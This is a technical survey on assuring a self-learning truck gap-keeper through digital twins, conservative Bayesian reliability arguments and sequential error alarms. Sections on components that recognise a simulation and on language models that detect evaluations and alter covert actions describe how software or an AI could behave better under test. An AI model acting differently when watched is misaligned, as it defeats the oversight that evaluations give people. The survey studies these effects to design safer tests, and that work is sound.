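A digital twin that permits a range of gaps, such as 20 m to 30 m, needs no update as long as the gap-keeper's improvements keep the gap within that range. However, engineers have to show that every gap in the range is safe.

This is harder when several quantities vary together. A gap of 20 m is safe if both trucks drive at 22 m/s. If the follower drives at 24 m/s instead, the fallback needs almost 25 m, so a gap of 30 m is still safe. But if the twin permits gaps from 20 m and closing speeds up to 2 m/s as separate ranges, it also permits a 20 m gap at a closing speed of 2 m/s, which is unsafe. The twin has to restrict the combinations as well, for example by requiring a longer gap at a higher closing speed.

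### When to update the twin

A gap-keeper that learns something outside the range needs a new twin. *Integrating Machine Learning and Uncertainty Quantification for Real-Time Decision-Making in Digital Twins* (2026) recommends adapting a twin only after a change has persisted and a check has confirmed that the twin's predictions, or the decisions based on them, are no longer good enough. The size of the update depends on what has changed. Michael, David and Bork (2024), in *Digital Twin Evolution for Sustainable Smart Ecosystems*, distinguish re-calibrating a model, which adjusts its parameters, from re-modelling it. If the brakes have worn, engineers only have to update the braking figure. But if the gap-keeper has learned to react to the vehicle in front of the leader, and its twin has no input for that vehicle, they have to build a new model.

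*A Continual Validation, Updating, and Decision-Making Framework for Self-Adaptive Digital Twins* (Chen, Tsai and colleagues, 2026) automates the whole process for twins that are neural networks. The program monitors how the network's parameters would have to change to fit the latest data. If the pattern of these changes shifts, the program trains a small set of additional parameters and leaves the existing ones unchanged. The new twin replaces the old one only if a statistical test shows that it predicts better. The updated twins predicted more accurately in two simulations, one of which modeled metal 3D printing with gradually changing material properties. In the printing simulation, the controller also broke fewer of its limits than it did with the other methods tested.

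These twins modelled physical processes, not software that learns. Chen, Tsai and colleagues also warn that updating a model on recent data can make it accurate only under current conditions. A week of quiet traffic could make the truck's twin better at modelling quiet traffic and worse at modelling emergency braking. The twin would still pass a test on data from that week, so the test should include staged emergency stops.

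### Knowledge equivalence

Zhang, Bahsoon and colleagues (2022), in *Knowledge Equivalence in Digital Twins of Intelligent Systems*, propose comparing what a component and its twin have learned. Let p be what an agent perceives, k its knowledge, and π the rule by which it chooses an action. An agent with knowledge k and a twin with knowledge k′ are equivalent if

π(p, k) = π(p, k′) for every possible p,

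so that they would act alike in every situation. Nobody can test every situation, so Zhang and colleagues compare the knowledge directly and update the twin when the difference exceeds a threshold.

They tried this with simulated drones that had to keep at least two cameras on every important object. Each drone learned which others to ask for help. A number for each pair of drones rose by 1 whenever both covered the same important object, and shrank by 10% at every time step. One simulator served as the real world and another as the twin, with deliberate differences between them. For example, "real" objects drifted three degrees to the left of their course, but the twin's model did not include this drift.

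The first experiment tested whether a twin needs the learned numbers. At each update, the twin received the current positions and either kept its old numbers, reset them to zero or copied the real ones. In all six scenarios, with 300 runs each, copying gave the smallest average error in the predicted share of covered objects, but the results varied a lot between runs.

The second experiment compared three triggers for an update: a difference in positions, in learned numbers or in actions. More updates make a twin more accurate but cost computing time, so Zhang and colleagues scored each trigger on the trade-off, with 1 as the best score. Learned numbers beat positions in 11 of 12 scenarios, but never by more than about 0.015. The advantage appeared mainly when the twin had to be very accurate. Two drones can watch the same object from slightly different places without any effect on the result,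 so comparing positions triggers needless updates. Comparing actions scored worst but used the least memory. (The printed formula for the difference in actions actually gives the share of actions that agree. Engineers who copied it would update the twin when it was right.)

For the truck, this suggests comparing what the gap-keeper and its twin have learned about braking, rather than small differences in their gaps, such as 20.5 m and 21 m. But the twins in the experiment ran the same program as the drones, and comparing their knowledge required access to that knowledge. With a black box, the truck can compare only actions. Emergencies will also be rare, so the gap-keeper and its twin could agree for months and still brake differently in one.

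An equivalent twin also reproduces the component's errors, so if the gap-keeper overestimates its braking power, the twin must too. The twin is therefore useful for predicting what the gap-keeper will do, but other parts of the simulation have to check whether that is safe. The braking power used in that check should come from a separate measurement and the safety rule from engineers, and updates to the twin should change neither.

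### Improvement, fault or attack

This separation lets the truck find out whether a new behaviour is safe, but not what caused it. Cioroaica and colleagues wrote in 2022 that no engineering solution could yet distinguish robots' occasional adaptations from occasional failures that somebody had planted.

Records can help narrow down the cause afterwards. If the operator has saved the gap-keeper's state from March and everything it recorded until June, engineers can let the March version learn from those recordings on a separate computer. If it also arrives at 14 m, learning explains the change, and they can check whether the data included wet roads. If it stays near 25 m, something other than the recorded learning changed the software, and they should inspect the updates. The method works only if learning gives the same result each time, or if engineers repeat it often enough to see how much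 the result varies. It would also miss an attacker who had tampered with the recordings, since the March version would learn the same wrong behaviour from them.

### Components that recognise a simulation

All these comparisons assume that the component and its twin behave in a test as they do on the road. The 2022 paper on robots describes how a program might detect that it is in a simulation. Because the simulation runs faster than real time, the program may enter the same state more often than it could in reality. For example, a gap-keeper that counts 460 emergency stops in an hour is probably in a simulation. Engineers can hide the passing of time from a program, but Cioroaica and colleagues think this takes too much computation for a fast simulation.

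In their 2019 paper on monitoring, Cioroaica and colleagues accept that they cannot prevent general software from detecting an evaluation, so they reduce the twin to a value table. Because a table has no clock or counter, it can't behave better during a test. The split into separate timing, function and communication models in the 2022 paper also serves this purpose.

However, a table can hold only limited detail. With ten levels each for speed, gap, closing speed and the leader's braking, it needs 10,000 entries. If it also covers the three previous readings of each input, it needs 10¹⁶. Engineers would have to leave out most of the history, although much of what the gap-keeper learns may depend on it.

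The table also protects only the twin. After the component has learned, somebody has to fill in the table again, either by taking the supplier's word for the new behaviour or by feeding test inputs to the component and recording its outputs. The component might recognise those test inputs as well.

### What language models do when tested

The measurements of test recognition were made on language models. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models whether transcripts came from an evaluation or from real use, using 413 of the first kind and 333 of the second. Their score is the chance that a model rates a random evaluation transcript as more test-like than a random real one, so guessing gives 0.5. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89. Within each of the three commercial model families, the newest model scored highest.

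The researchers asked directly, so these scores measure what models can recognise, but not what they notice unasked or whether they act on it. In 2025, Schoen and colleagues from Apollo Research and OpenAI studied the effect on behaviour. According to *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026), they found that adding or removing reasoning about being tested changed how often models took covert actions.

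Other results conflict with this. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites Knecht and colleagues, who found that models' statements about being tested had little effect on their behaviour, and Nayan and colleagues, who found that recognising a test and acting on that recognition vary independently. A model may also recognise a test without mentioning it. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that all six models examined distinguish internally between evaluation and real use.

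A component's ability to recognise a simulation can also change with training. Li and colleagues cite a report by the AI company Anthropic in which the share of cases where one model mentioned being tested rose from 20% to 80% during training. A component that can't recognise a simulation today may therefore be able to after it learns more.

Much of this may not apply to a gap-keeper. It receives speeds and distances, not text, and these experiments give no reason to expect it to reason about being tested. It could still behave differently in a simulation for simpler reasons. An attacker could add a few lines of code that check for signs of a simulation. The gap-keeper could also have learned, without anyone intending it, to respond to a difference between simulated and real inputs, such as radar noise that the simulator leaves out.

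Engineers can look for such differences by training a separate program to tell simulated inputs from recorded ones. If the program does much better than chance, the gap-keeper could in principle use the same clues. If it does no better than chance, there may still be clues it did not detect.

### The twin's error and the truck's margin

How accurate a digital twin has to be depends on its purpose. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) notes that a model good enough for monitoring may not be good enough for deciding on an intervention. For the truck, engineers can state the required accuracy in metres and test whether the twin still meets it after the gap-keeper has learned.

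The engineers would save one copy of the gap-keeper before it learns on the road and another three months later. Both copies would go through the same staged situations on a test track, including hard braking, late messages and cars cutting in, with new and worn brakes. For each run, the engineers would subtract the smallest actual gap from the smallest gap the twin predicted. They would test the later copy twice, once with the old twin and once with an updated one. Because the twin's predictions are compared with gaps measured on the track and not with the gap-keeper, the test would also reveal mistakes that the twin and the gap-keeper share.

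The drone experiment comes closest to this because it compared outdated twins with updated ones. But its "real world" was another simulation, and it measured how many objects the cameras covered. The papers by Cioroaica and colleagues on timing, monitoring and robots report no such measurement for a component that has learned.

Suppose the twin overestimates the smallest gap by at most 1 m in 99% of runs before learning, and by at most 4 m afterwards. The fallback needs 16.7 m, so the predicted gap has to be at least 17.7 m before learning and 20.7 m afterwards. The old twin is no longer accurate enough to justify a gap of 20 m, although it is still accurate enough to justify 25 m. If an update reduces the error to 2 m, the requirement falls to 18.7 m, and the truck can follow at 20 m again.

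## Does evidence from before a change count after it?

Each hour that a learning truck drives without a failure is evidence about the version that was driving at the time. Subjective logic can discount this record after an update, but someone has to choose by how much. Conservative Bayesian inference instead starts from a few beliefs that an assessor can defend, and calculates how much the old record should count if those beliefs are true.

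### The worst case consistent with a few beliefs

Ordinary Bayesian inference needs a complete prior distribution, which gives a probability for every possible range of failure rates. Few assessors could justify one for rates too low to observe. Conservative Bayesian inference needs only one or two statements, such as 90% confidence that the software has no dangerous faults. Many prior distributions are consistent with such a statement, and the assessor uses the least favourable result from among them.

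Let q be the assessor's confidence that the truck's software has no dangerous faults, and suppose it has run for t hours without a dangerous failure. If it does have such faults, let x be the chance that it would have survived those t hours anyway. The chance that it survives another t hours is then

(q + (1 − q)x²)/(q + (1 − q)x).

Because x is unknown, the method uses the value that makes this fraction smallest. For q = 0.9, that value is about 0.487, which means faulty software had roughly an even chance of running this long without a failure, and the fraction is 97.4%. The fraction is larger when x is close to 0, because the faults would almost certainly have shown up already, or close to 1, because they would probably stay hidden for the next t hours too.

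The guarantee falls to 94% for the next 5t hours and approaches 90% for an unlimited period. It cannot fall below 90%, because software without dangerous faults never fails dangerously.

If a change means the earlier record no longer counts, the guarantee drops to 90%, even for the next hour, because a faulty new version might fail immediately. The 90% also has to apply to the new version, so if it came from an inspection of the old code, the assessor has to justify it again.

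A prior is conservative only for a particular claim, model and set of evidence, as Salako and Muhammad (2025) stress in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*. In the example, the worst value of x is 0.487 for the next t hours but 0.69 for the next 5t hours. An assessor who used 0.487 for both periods would get too favourable an answer for the longer one.

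### Where the 90% could come from

In *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation*, Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022) consider it plausible to have substantial confidence that a very simple system has no dangerous faults, but generally not that vehicle control relying on machine learning has none. In the truck, such confidence would be more plausible for the switching check and plain braking than for the gap-keeper. They add that nobody can estimate a monitor's effectiveness independently of the vehicle it monitors. An unchanged check may therefore become less effective if learning changes the mistakes the gap-keeper makes.

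For more complex software, an assessor can instead state a confidence that the failure probability is below some small bound, but predictions can then never be better than that bound. If the bound is one failure in 1,000 trips, the assessor must still assume that rate after a billion trips without a failure.

A strong prior belief can greatly reduce the amount of testing needed. US drivers have about one fatality per 100 million miles. Bishop and colleagues cite a calculation that a self-driving vehicle must drive 275 million miles without a fatality to show with 95% confidence that it matches this rate. An assessor who is already 90% confident that the vehicle is a hundred times safer than US drivers needs only 69 million fatality-free miles.

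### Raising exposure in stages

An operator can start with a few trucks and use their record to justify a larger trial. Bishop and colleagues call this "confidence bootstrapping". To justify further operation, the operator needs some prior confidence that the software is free of faults. The table gives the prior confidence needed for different amounts of further operation and different levels of certainty that no mishap will occur.

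| Future operation, as a multiple of past operation | For 90% confidence | For 95% confidence | For 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 67% | 82% | 96% |
| 3 | 80% | 90% | 98% |
| 5 | 84% | 92% | 98% |
| 10 | 86% | 93% | 99% |

With a prior confidence of 80%, an operator that wants a 90% chance of no mishap can plan three times as much further operation as it has already completed. In an example by Bishop and colleagues, one test vehicle runs for a month, then three run for a month, then nine. If those 13 vehicle-months pass without a mishap, the operator can plan another 39, which is 4.3 months for nine vehicles.

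The first month, however, has no earlier record to support it, so its guarantee is only 80%. Other road users bear the remaining risk, and the calculation does not justify imposing it on them.

A growing fleet also uses up its guarantee faster. If the factory adds vehicles at a constant rate, total operation grows with the square of time. A guarantee that covers five times as much further operation then lasts only √6 − 1, or about 1.45, times as long as production has run so far. After five years of production, the guarantee lasts another 7.2 years, or 5.8 if the factory doubles its production rate at that point.

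*Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (Rushby, Littlewood and Strigini, 2014) suggests that aircraft certification already works roughly like this. About 1,000 test flights cannot justify the tens of millions of flights that an aircraft type may make, but they may justify six months of service with a small fleet. Experience from those six months then helps to justify the next six.

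A single mishap invalidates the argument, because it proves that the software had a fault. The argument also assumes that neither the vehicle nor its use changes. Bishop and colleagues think it could still accommodate frequent upgrades if someone shows convincingly that they do not reduce safety. An assessor could then apply the old version's record to the new one, and any resulting error would only make the assessment too pessimistic.

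### When a better version replaces an old one

An assessor can rarely be certain that a new version is no worse. Littlewood, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced*, therefore give this belief a probability, c. If the old system is known to fail with probability p each time it has to act, the worst case for the new one, before any tests, is an expected failure probability of

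1 − c(1 − p).

For p = 0.001 and c = 0.9, this is about 10%, because the new system may fail every time in the one case in ten where it is worse.

Tests soon rule out such extremes. Suppose the assessor does not know p but is 99% confident that it is at most 0.001, and c is again 0.9. The worst-case failure probability is 11% without tests of the new system, 0.5% after ten successful tests and 0.104% after 1,000. But more successes can never bring it below 0.1%, because the new system might be exactly as good as the old one, and the old one might have a failure probability of 0.001. If the assessor can also justify 50% confidence that the old system had no faults, 10,000 successful tests reduce the worst-case probability to 0.0037%.

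Littlewood and colleagues also found that an assessor who is certain the new system is better can still be too optimistic if they take the old system's distribution of failure probabilities as the prior and update it with the new system's tests. Suppose the old truck software has a 90% chance of being faultless and a 10% chance of a fault that causes a failure once in 100 trips. Such a fault would almost certainly show up in 500 test trips. If the update partly repairs the fault, so that it causes a failure only once in 500 trips, it has a 37% chance of causing no failures in the test. After 500 trips without a failure, the new version's expected failure probability is therefore about 11 times as high as the assessor would calculate from the old distribution.

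The suggestion by Bishop and colleagues to treat old evidence as if it came from the new version therefore needs care once that version has its own record. Evaluators cannot simply add the two records together, even if every change is an improvement.

Doubt about the improvement can also increase the testing required. In one example by Littlewood and colleagues, the assessor has a complete prior for the old system and 90% confidence in the improvement. Reaching a worst-case expected failure probability of 0.000114 then takes 100,000 successful tests. A classical test of the new system alone needs about 40,400 to support that figure as an upper limit with 99% confidence. The two claims are not quite the same, but the comparison suggests that an old record combined with a doubtful improvement may save no testing.

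### Vehicles that evolve and roads that change

Later work applies this reasoning to self-driving vehicles. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) covers both a new version of a vehicle and the same vehicle in a new environment. Aghazadeh Chakherlou, Salako and Strigini (2022), in *Arguing safety of an improved autonomous vehicle from safe operation*, extend the argument that operation before a change supports safety after it, again assuming the change is an improvement. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, describe a related result that adds prior confidence that the software is fault-free. This result shows that earlier operation can strengthen a claim when there are few data from after the change.

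The most recent example, in *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026), is a vehicle that has driven in a city in winter and will now drive there, unchanged, in summer. Difficult situations make up 14% of winter driving and 9% of summer driving, so the assessor is 90% confident that summer is no more dangerous. For each season, the assessor is also 80% confident that the vehicle fails in at most one situation in 10,000. The aim is to show that, in summer, it fails in at most one situation in 1,000.

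After 200 summer situations without a failure, the published confidence in this claim is 84.4% without winter data and about 89.9% with 1,000 winter situations. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues estimate that the 1,000 winter situations replace about 120 summer ones. More winter data would add little, because the confidence also depends on how sure the assessor is that summer is no worse than winter.

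These figures appear too high for a worst case. One prior that meets the stated conditions gives an 80% chance that the vehicle fails once in 10,000 situations and a 20% chance that it fails slightly more than once in 1,000. Without winter data, this prior gives a confidence of 82.7%, not the published 84.4%. With 1,000 winter situations, another permitted prior gives 84.7% instead of 89.9%. The benefit of the winter record may therefore be much smaller than published.

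The premise is also easier to defend for weather than for learning. Weather records can show that summer has less rain, but not that a camera works poorly in low sun. No such records exist for what a gap-keeper will learn next, and Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues leave software updates to future work.

### When a flawless record lowers confidence

All the calculations so far treat trips as independent, but failures often come in groups. A truck that misjudges ice will probably do so again on the next icy trip. In a component that learns, a bad update can cause the same mistake on every trip until the next update.

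Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, model this with two numbers. The first, x, is now the probability that a randomly chosen test fails. The second, λ, is the probability that a failure is followed by another failure. The chance of n successes in a row is

(1 − x)(1 − (1 − λ)x/(1 − x))^(n−1).

If the tests are independent, λ equals x and the formula reduces to (1 − x)^n. Software that fails 1% of tests then has about a 1 in 23,000 chance of passing 1,000 in a row. With λ = 0.9 the chance is 36%, and with λ = 1 it is 99%, because every test has the same result as the first. This could happen if a truck always failed on ice and never on dry roads, and all the tests took place in the same road conditions.

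In *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022), they report that a long series of successes can eventually lower an assessor's confidence. An invented example shows how. Suppose the assessor believes before testing that the truck software is

- 90% likely to be good, with independent failures once in 10,000 trips,
- 8% likely to be bad, with independent failures once in 100 trips,
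- 2% likely to be bad in the other way, with a 1% chance of failing on every test trip and a 99% chance of failing on none.

| Trips without a failure | Confidence that the software is good |
|---|---|
| 0 | 90.0% |
| 1,000 | 97.6% |
| 10,000 | 94.4% |
| 30,000 | 69.4% |
| 50,000 | 23.4% |

The first 1,000 failure-free trips practically rule out bad software with independent failures, so confidence rises. After that, more failure-free trips start to lower confidence, because good software would be expected to fail about five times in 50,000 trips, whereas software whose failures all come together would be as likely to pass 50,000 trips as ten.

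One isolated failure can therefore justify more confidence than no failures. If the software fails once in 10,000 trips and succeeds on all the others, its failures do not all come together, and confidence that it is good rises to almost 100%. Salako and Zhao report that some failures can support more confidence than none, although each additional failure usually requires much more testing.

An assessor might reasonably object that 50,000 flawless trips suggest software that fails less often than once in 10,000 trips, a possibility the example excludes. If the assessor assigns half of the 90% to software with no faults, confidence after 50,000 trips is about 96%. The assessor has to justify that belief before the test, because adding it afterwards would only explain away an awkward result. Varying the conditions also helps, because a test on both icy and dry roads would expose the software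 that fails only on ice.

### What the log leaves out

Old evidence also loses value if the log does not record what kind of failure occurred. Salako and Muhammad (2026) examine a safety monitor that either allows a vehicle's planned action or intervenes. The monitor can fail by braking needlessly or by missing a danger. In their hypothetical example, it makes 50,000 decisions and fails twice in each way. A log that recorded only the total of four failures would look the same for a monitor that missed four dangers. Salako and Muhammad found that such data can lead to dangerously optimistic conclusions even when the assessor tries to use them conservatively.

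The problem is especially serious when the system changes. If a truck's monitor made four needless interventions before an update and missed four dangers after it, a log of totals would show no difference. Salako and Muhammad recommend recording the software version and inputs with each decision where possible. This would also let an assessor match each result to the version that produced it.

Some results remain uncertain even in a detailed log. If the monitor brakes and nothing happens, engineers have to simulate what would have happened without the braking. The paper does not model mistakes in those judgements.

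### Is a change probably an improvement?

Littlewood and colleagues give several grounds for believing that a new version is no worse than the old one. Programmers who repair a known fault succeed more often than they do harm, so Littlewood and colleagues suggest c = 0.5 as a cautious value. A new runtime check can prevent some of the old system's failures, and program analysis can sometimes compare the two versions directly. None of these grounds gives certainty. Engineers reused a navigation unit from the Ariane 4 rocket in the Ariane 5, for example, wrongly believing that conditions would be no more demanding.

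A gap-keeper that changes itself without review has little of this support, because it isn't repairing a known fault or adding checks, and nobody analyses the result before it drives. Bishop and colleagues also warn that attempts to repair a learning system may make its failure probability rise and fall without lasting improvement. The language-model agents that became less safe while improving at their tasks are another reason not to infer safety from better performance.

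Limiting the change would give the strongest support for using earlier evidence after it. If the gap-keeper may only lengthen its gap, a change cannot make an emergency stop harder, at least at the same speed and with the same brakes. But this limit would prevent it from learning to follow more closely, which is how it saves fuel.

Engineers could also test every proposed change automatically and reject those that perform worse. The filter's record would then be the evidence for c. To show with 99% confidence that at most one accepted change in 100 is harmful, they would need about 460 accepted changes in a row without a harmful one. At one change a week, this would take almost nine years. They would also have to recognise a harmful change, and they cannot measure a small rise in a very low failure rate in a week. In practice they would have to compare something measurable, such as the stopping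 margin in staged emergencies.

### How often changes may come

Suppose each change has a fixed probability of introducing no dangerous fault, regardless of earlier changes, and later changes never remove such faults. The table shows the probability that the software is free of dangerous faults after a year, if we are 90% confident that it has none at the start.

| Chance that a change introduces no dangerous fault | Monthly changes | Weekly changes | Daily changes |
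|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 25% | 0.4% | practically 0% |
| 99% | 80% | 53% | 2% |
| 99.9% | 89% | 85% | 62% |

These are also the guarantees that the trucks get through the year without a dangerous failure, before counting evidence from the year itself. Unchanged software would keep its 90% guarantee, but weekly changes that are each 99% safe would reduce it to slightly above 50% within a year.

Some evidence accumulates within each week. If the assessor starts with 90% confidence in the new version, half a week without a failure justifies 97.4% confidence that the other half will also be failure-free. When the next version arrives, the guarantee returns to 90% at best unless the assessor has a defensible belief about the change.

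A truck that revises its braking estimate after every stop might make 5,000 changes a year. The guarantee would stay at 85% only if no more than about one change in 87,000 introduced a dangerous fault. Engineers could not show this by assessing each change separately. But if they have already tested the braking formula for every permitted estimate, a revision is treated as normal operation, and the truck's earlier record still counts.

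## Do statistical alarms work while the system adapts?

If engineers cannot determine in advance whether a change is safe, they can let the truck keep learning and have a monitor raise an alarm when the truck's errors become too frequent. Suppose the truck forecasts its smallest gap over the next five seconds and subtracts a safety margin to get a lower bound. If the radar then measures a gap below that bound, the forecast counts as an error. The forecaster learns from the same measurements that the monitor uses to decide whether something has gone wrong. The alarm helps only if it rarely sounds without cause, sounds early enough, and triggers a response that improves matters.

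### Comparing new errors with old ones

Sequential risk monitoring tests whether a model has become worse than it was before deployment. Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2025), in *Monitoring Risks in Test-Time Adaptation*, build on a version that Podkopaev and Ramdas developed for models that do not change. Let R(0) be the model's original expected error and R(k) its expected error at step k of real use. The monitor is concerned with the running average

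R̄(t) = (R(1) + R(2) + … + R(t))/t.

It can observe only individual errors, so it calculates a lower bound L(t), which is the average observed error minus a correction that shrinks as data accumulate. From the original test data it calculates an upper bound U on the original error. The two bounds satisfy

P(R̄(t) ≥ L(t) at every step t) ≥ 1 − α₁ and P(R(0) ≤ U) ≥ 1 − α₂,

and the alarm sounds as soon as

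L(t) > U + ε,

where ε is the increase that the operator tolerates. If the true average never exceeds the original error by more than ε, the chance of ever raising a false alarm is at most α₁ + α₂.

The guarantee must hold at every step because an ordinary 95% confidence interval can be wrong each time someone calculates it. A truck that calculated one every second would eventually raise a false alarm. The sequential bound needs a larger correction to stay valid over time.

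Suppose U is 6% for the truck's forecasts and ε is 5 percentage points. The alarm then sounds when L(t) exceeds 11%. If 16% of forecasts have failed so far and the correction is 4 points, L(t) is 12%, so the truck raises the alarm.

A long good record delays this alarm, much as it delays a fall in a trust value. Suppose 5% of the first 10,000 forecasts fail, and then an update raises the failure rate to 30%. Even without the correction, the running average passes 11% only after about 3,160 more forecasts, which takes more than four hours at one forecast every five seconds.

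### Models that change and data without labels

Schirmer and colleagues extend the method to test-time adaptation by calculating each error with the current model, while U still describes the original model. The false-alarm guarantee still holds because it requires only independent data and errors within fixed limits. The model may change in any way, as long as its average error stays acceptable. This suits a learning component better than an alarm for any change in behaviour, because an improvement would set off that alarm too.

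The truck gets the right answer to each forecast from its radar five seconds later. A camera system that classifies objects usually gets no such answer, called a label. Schirmer and colleagues replace the missing labels with the model's own uncertainty, defined as 1 minus the probability it assigns to its most likely answer. Let u(k) be this uncertainty at step k and λ(k) a threshold above which the answer counts as uncertain. For errors that are simply right or wrong, their lower bound is in essence

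R̄(t) ≥ [average of P(u(k) > λ(k)) over steps 1 to t] − P(u(0) > λ(0) and the answer is right).

If the original model was uncertain but right in 8% of test cases, and the adapted model is uncertain in 40% of cases, the bound implies that the adapted model's error rate is at least 32%.

This holds only under an assumption about the substitute for labels. On average, the share of answers in use that are uncertain but right must not exceed the original share of such answers plus the share in use that are confident but wrong. Suppose the adapted model is uncertain but right in 25% of cases and confident but wrong in 3%. The assumption then fails, because 25% is more than 8% + 3%. The true error rate is 40% − 25% + 3% = 18%, rather than at least 32%, so the alarm may be false.

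The alarm can miss failures even when the assumption holds. A model that is confidently wrong in 30% of cases and uncertain in 10% satisfies the assumption, but the bound gives an error rate of only 2%. Adaptation can make a model overconfident in this way. TENT, a common adaptation method, trains the model to be more certain of its answers. Schirmer and colleagues therefore recalculate λ(k) after every update, using 1,000 labelled examples saved from the original data.

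They tested four adaptation methods on photographs, school portraits and satellite images. When strong noise suddenly degraded the photographs, the alarm sounded within 25 steps for every method. It stayed silent on undisturbed photographs and on the satellite images, where the error rose gradually but remained within the tolerance. When they made TENT learn so fast that it collapsed and assigned every photograph to the same class, the monitor detected the collapse shortly afterwards.

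The uncertainty measure failed for methods that adapt only a model's last layer, because they made the uncertainties too similar to separate right answers from wrong ones. As a result, the alarm missed severe shifts. Measuring how far an image lay from the nearest class's typical example worked better. An operator would have to know which substitute suits which method, and checking the assumption requires labels. Schirmer and colleagues also warn that the delay may be too long where late detection does much more harm than a false alarm. They allowed a 20% chance of a false alarm, which could mean 200 false alarms for 1,000 separately monitored trucks.

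### Betting that the error is too high

Timans, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *On Continuous Monitoring of Risk Violations under Unknown Shift*, treat the alarm as a bet. The monitor starts with a wealth M(0) of 1 and bets at every step that the failure rate exceeds a permitted rate δ:

M(t) = M(t − 1) × (1 + b(e(t) − δ)).

Here e(t) is 1 after a failure and 0 after a success, and b is the size of the bet, which may depend only on earlier results. If the probability of failure, given everything that has happened so far, never exceeds δ, the monitor's wealth does not grow on average, and the chance that it ever reaches 1/α is at most α. The monitor therefore raises the alarm when its wealth reaches 1/α. The method requires no assumption about how conditions change.

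With δ = 0.05 and b = 2, each success multiplies the wealth by 0.9 and each failure by 2.9. For α = 0.05, the alarm level is 20. If 30% of forecasts fail from the start, the wealth typically reaches 20 after about 12 forecasts. But if the truck first makes 1,000 forecasts at the permitted 5% failure rate, the wealth shrinks to less than 10⁻²⁰, and the alarm takes about 200 forecasts after the rate rises to 30%. A monitor that varies its bets can reduce this delay.

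Timans and colleagues run one such bet for each candidate setting, such as several possible safety margins. The guarantee holds over time for each setting, but not for a truck that keeps switching to whichever setting looks best. A standard correction for 20 settings would raise the alarm level from 20 to 400 and double the delay in the example to about 24 forecasts. The method also needs a label after every decision. Timans and colleagues leave safe model updates to future work.

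### Margins that correct themselves

Adaptive conformal inference, which Lin and colleagues used for their racing cars, adjusts the margin after each result instead of raising an alarm. Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, proved that this brings the long-run failure rate to its target whatever the data. Persistent failures eventually make the margin infinite, so the next bound cannot fail, while persistent successes shrink it until a bound fails.

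This proof guarantees nothing about any single forecast. A method could give an infinite margin nine times and then a bound that is certain to fail, and its failure rate would be exactly 10%. None of those ten forecasts would be useful to the truck, and the tenth would be dangerous.

The method did better on real data than in this worst case. Gibbs and Candès applied it to stock-market volatility, including the volatility of Fannie Mae, the US mortgage company, during the 2008 financial crisis. They also simulated election-night vote predictions, with counties reporting from east to west. The method's success rate varied around 90% by about as much as chance alone would produce, while the success rate with a fixed setting strayed much further. However, they averaged the stock results over 500 trading days, so a few very bad weeks could go unnoticed.

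Gibbs and Candès also derived a bound on the average gap between the failure rate at a single moment and the target. The bound assumes a particular model of how conditions change and a forecaster that is never retrained. *Conformal Inference for Online Prediction with Arbitrary Distribution Shifts* (2022) says these assumptions can't reasonably be expected to hold in practice, and gives a bound for a later method that doesn't require them.

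Enforcing the average failure rate too strictly can make individual forecasts worse. If each forecast has a 10% chance of failing, the number of failures in 10,000 independent forecasts typically varies by about 30 either side of 1,000. *The cost of enforcing long-run coverage* (Gui, Barber and Ma, 2026) shows that a method can't keep the count much closer to 1,000 than this without repeatedly departing from the correct margin. For example, after unusually few failures by chance, it has to narrow a margin that was already correct. The paper finds no such added error, apart from constant factors, if the limits are no tighter than chance variation. Its result for one-sided limits suggests that the truck could strictly limit excess failures and leave a shortage of failures uncorrected.

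### When one event counts many times

These guarantees leave open what happens when a model learns from the same errors its monitor uses. In *The Premise Is the Problem*, Han, Li and colleagues (2026) tested this with three frozen forecasting models. Each model predicted the next 96 values of a series, such as road traffic, electricity use or the weather. A small program, the adapter, learned from earlier errors to correct these forecasts.

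The monitor ranked each new error score among earlier ones and bet that the scores were rising. If the scores are exchangeable, meaning their order carries no information, every rank is equally likely and the chance of ever raising a false alarm is at most 5%. Han and colleagues used five public data series with no added disturbance, and all 135 runs of the three main versions of the monitored system raised at least one alarm. The textbook form of the monitor, which keeps every earlier score and never resets its betting wealth, crossed the alarm level in all 180 runs. With exchangeable scores, at most about nine of those runs would be expected to cross it.

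To find the cause, they built an artificial series in which nothing changed and gave the monitor the true forecast and noise level. In one version, each forecast had fresh random noise. In the other, successive forecasts covered overlapping stretches of the series, as they do in practice, so neighbouring labels shared 95 of their 96 values. The textbook monitor crossed the alarm level in 2 or 3 of 60 runs with fresh noise and in 58 or 59 of 60 with overlap.

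The error score adds up 96 squared errors. When the forecast moves on by one step, one term leaves the sum and one enters, so an unusually large error stays in 96 successive scores. The correlation between scores k steps apart is

(96 − k)/96 for k < 96, and 0 from k = 96 on.

The monitor therefore counts one surprise as a long series of independent surprises. This can also happen in the truck if it makes a five-second forecast every second. When the leader brakes unexpectedly, five forecasts in a row may fail. In the betting example, one failure raises the wealth from 1 to 2.9, but five raise it to about 205, ten times the alarm level. A truck whose forecasts fail only 5% of the time on average could set off this alarm after a single event.

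The failure also occurred without learning. With the adapter learning, there were 1 or 2 crossings in 60 runs with fresh noise and 54 or 55 with overlap. But learning can itself cause false alarms. When the noise contained occasional extreme values, the learning version crossed in 11 of 60 runs even without overlap. In a separate simulation, the adapter was still estimating the noise level when monitoring began. As the estimate improved, the average score rose from 90.2 to 96.1, and all 60 runs raised alarms although nothing in the data was drifting. A longer warm-up period stopped these alarms.

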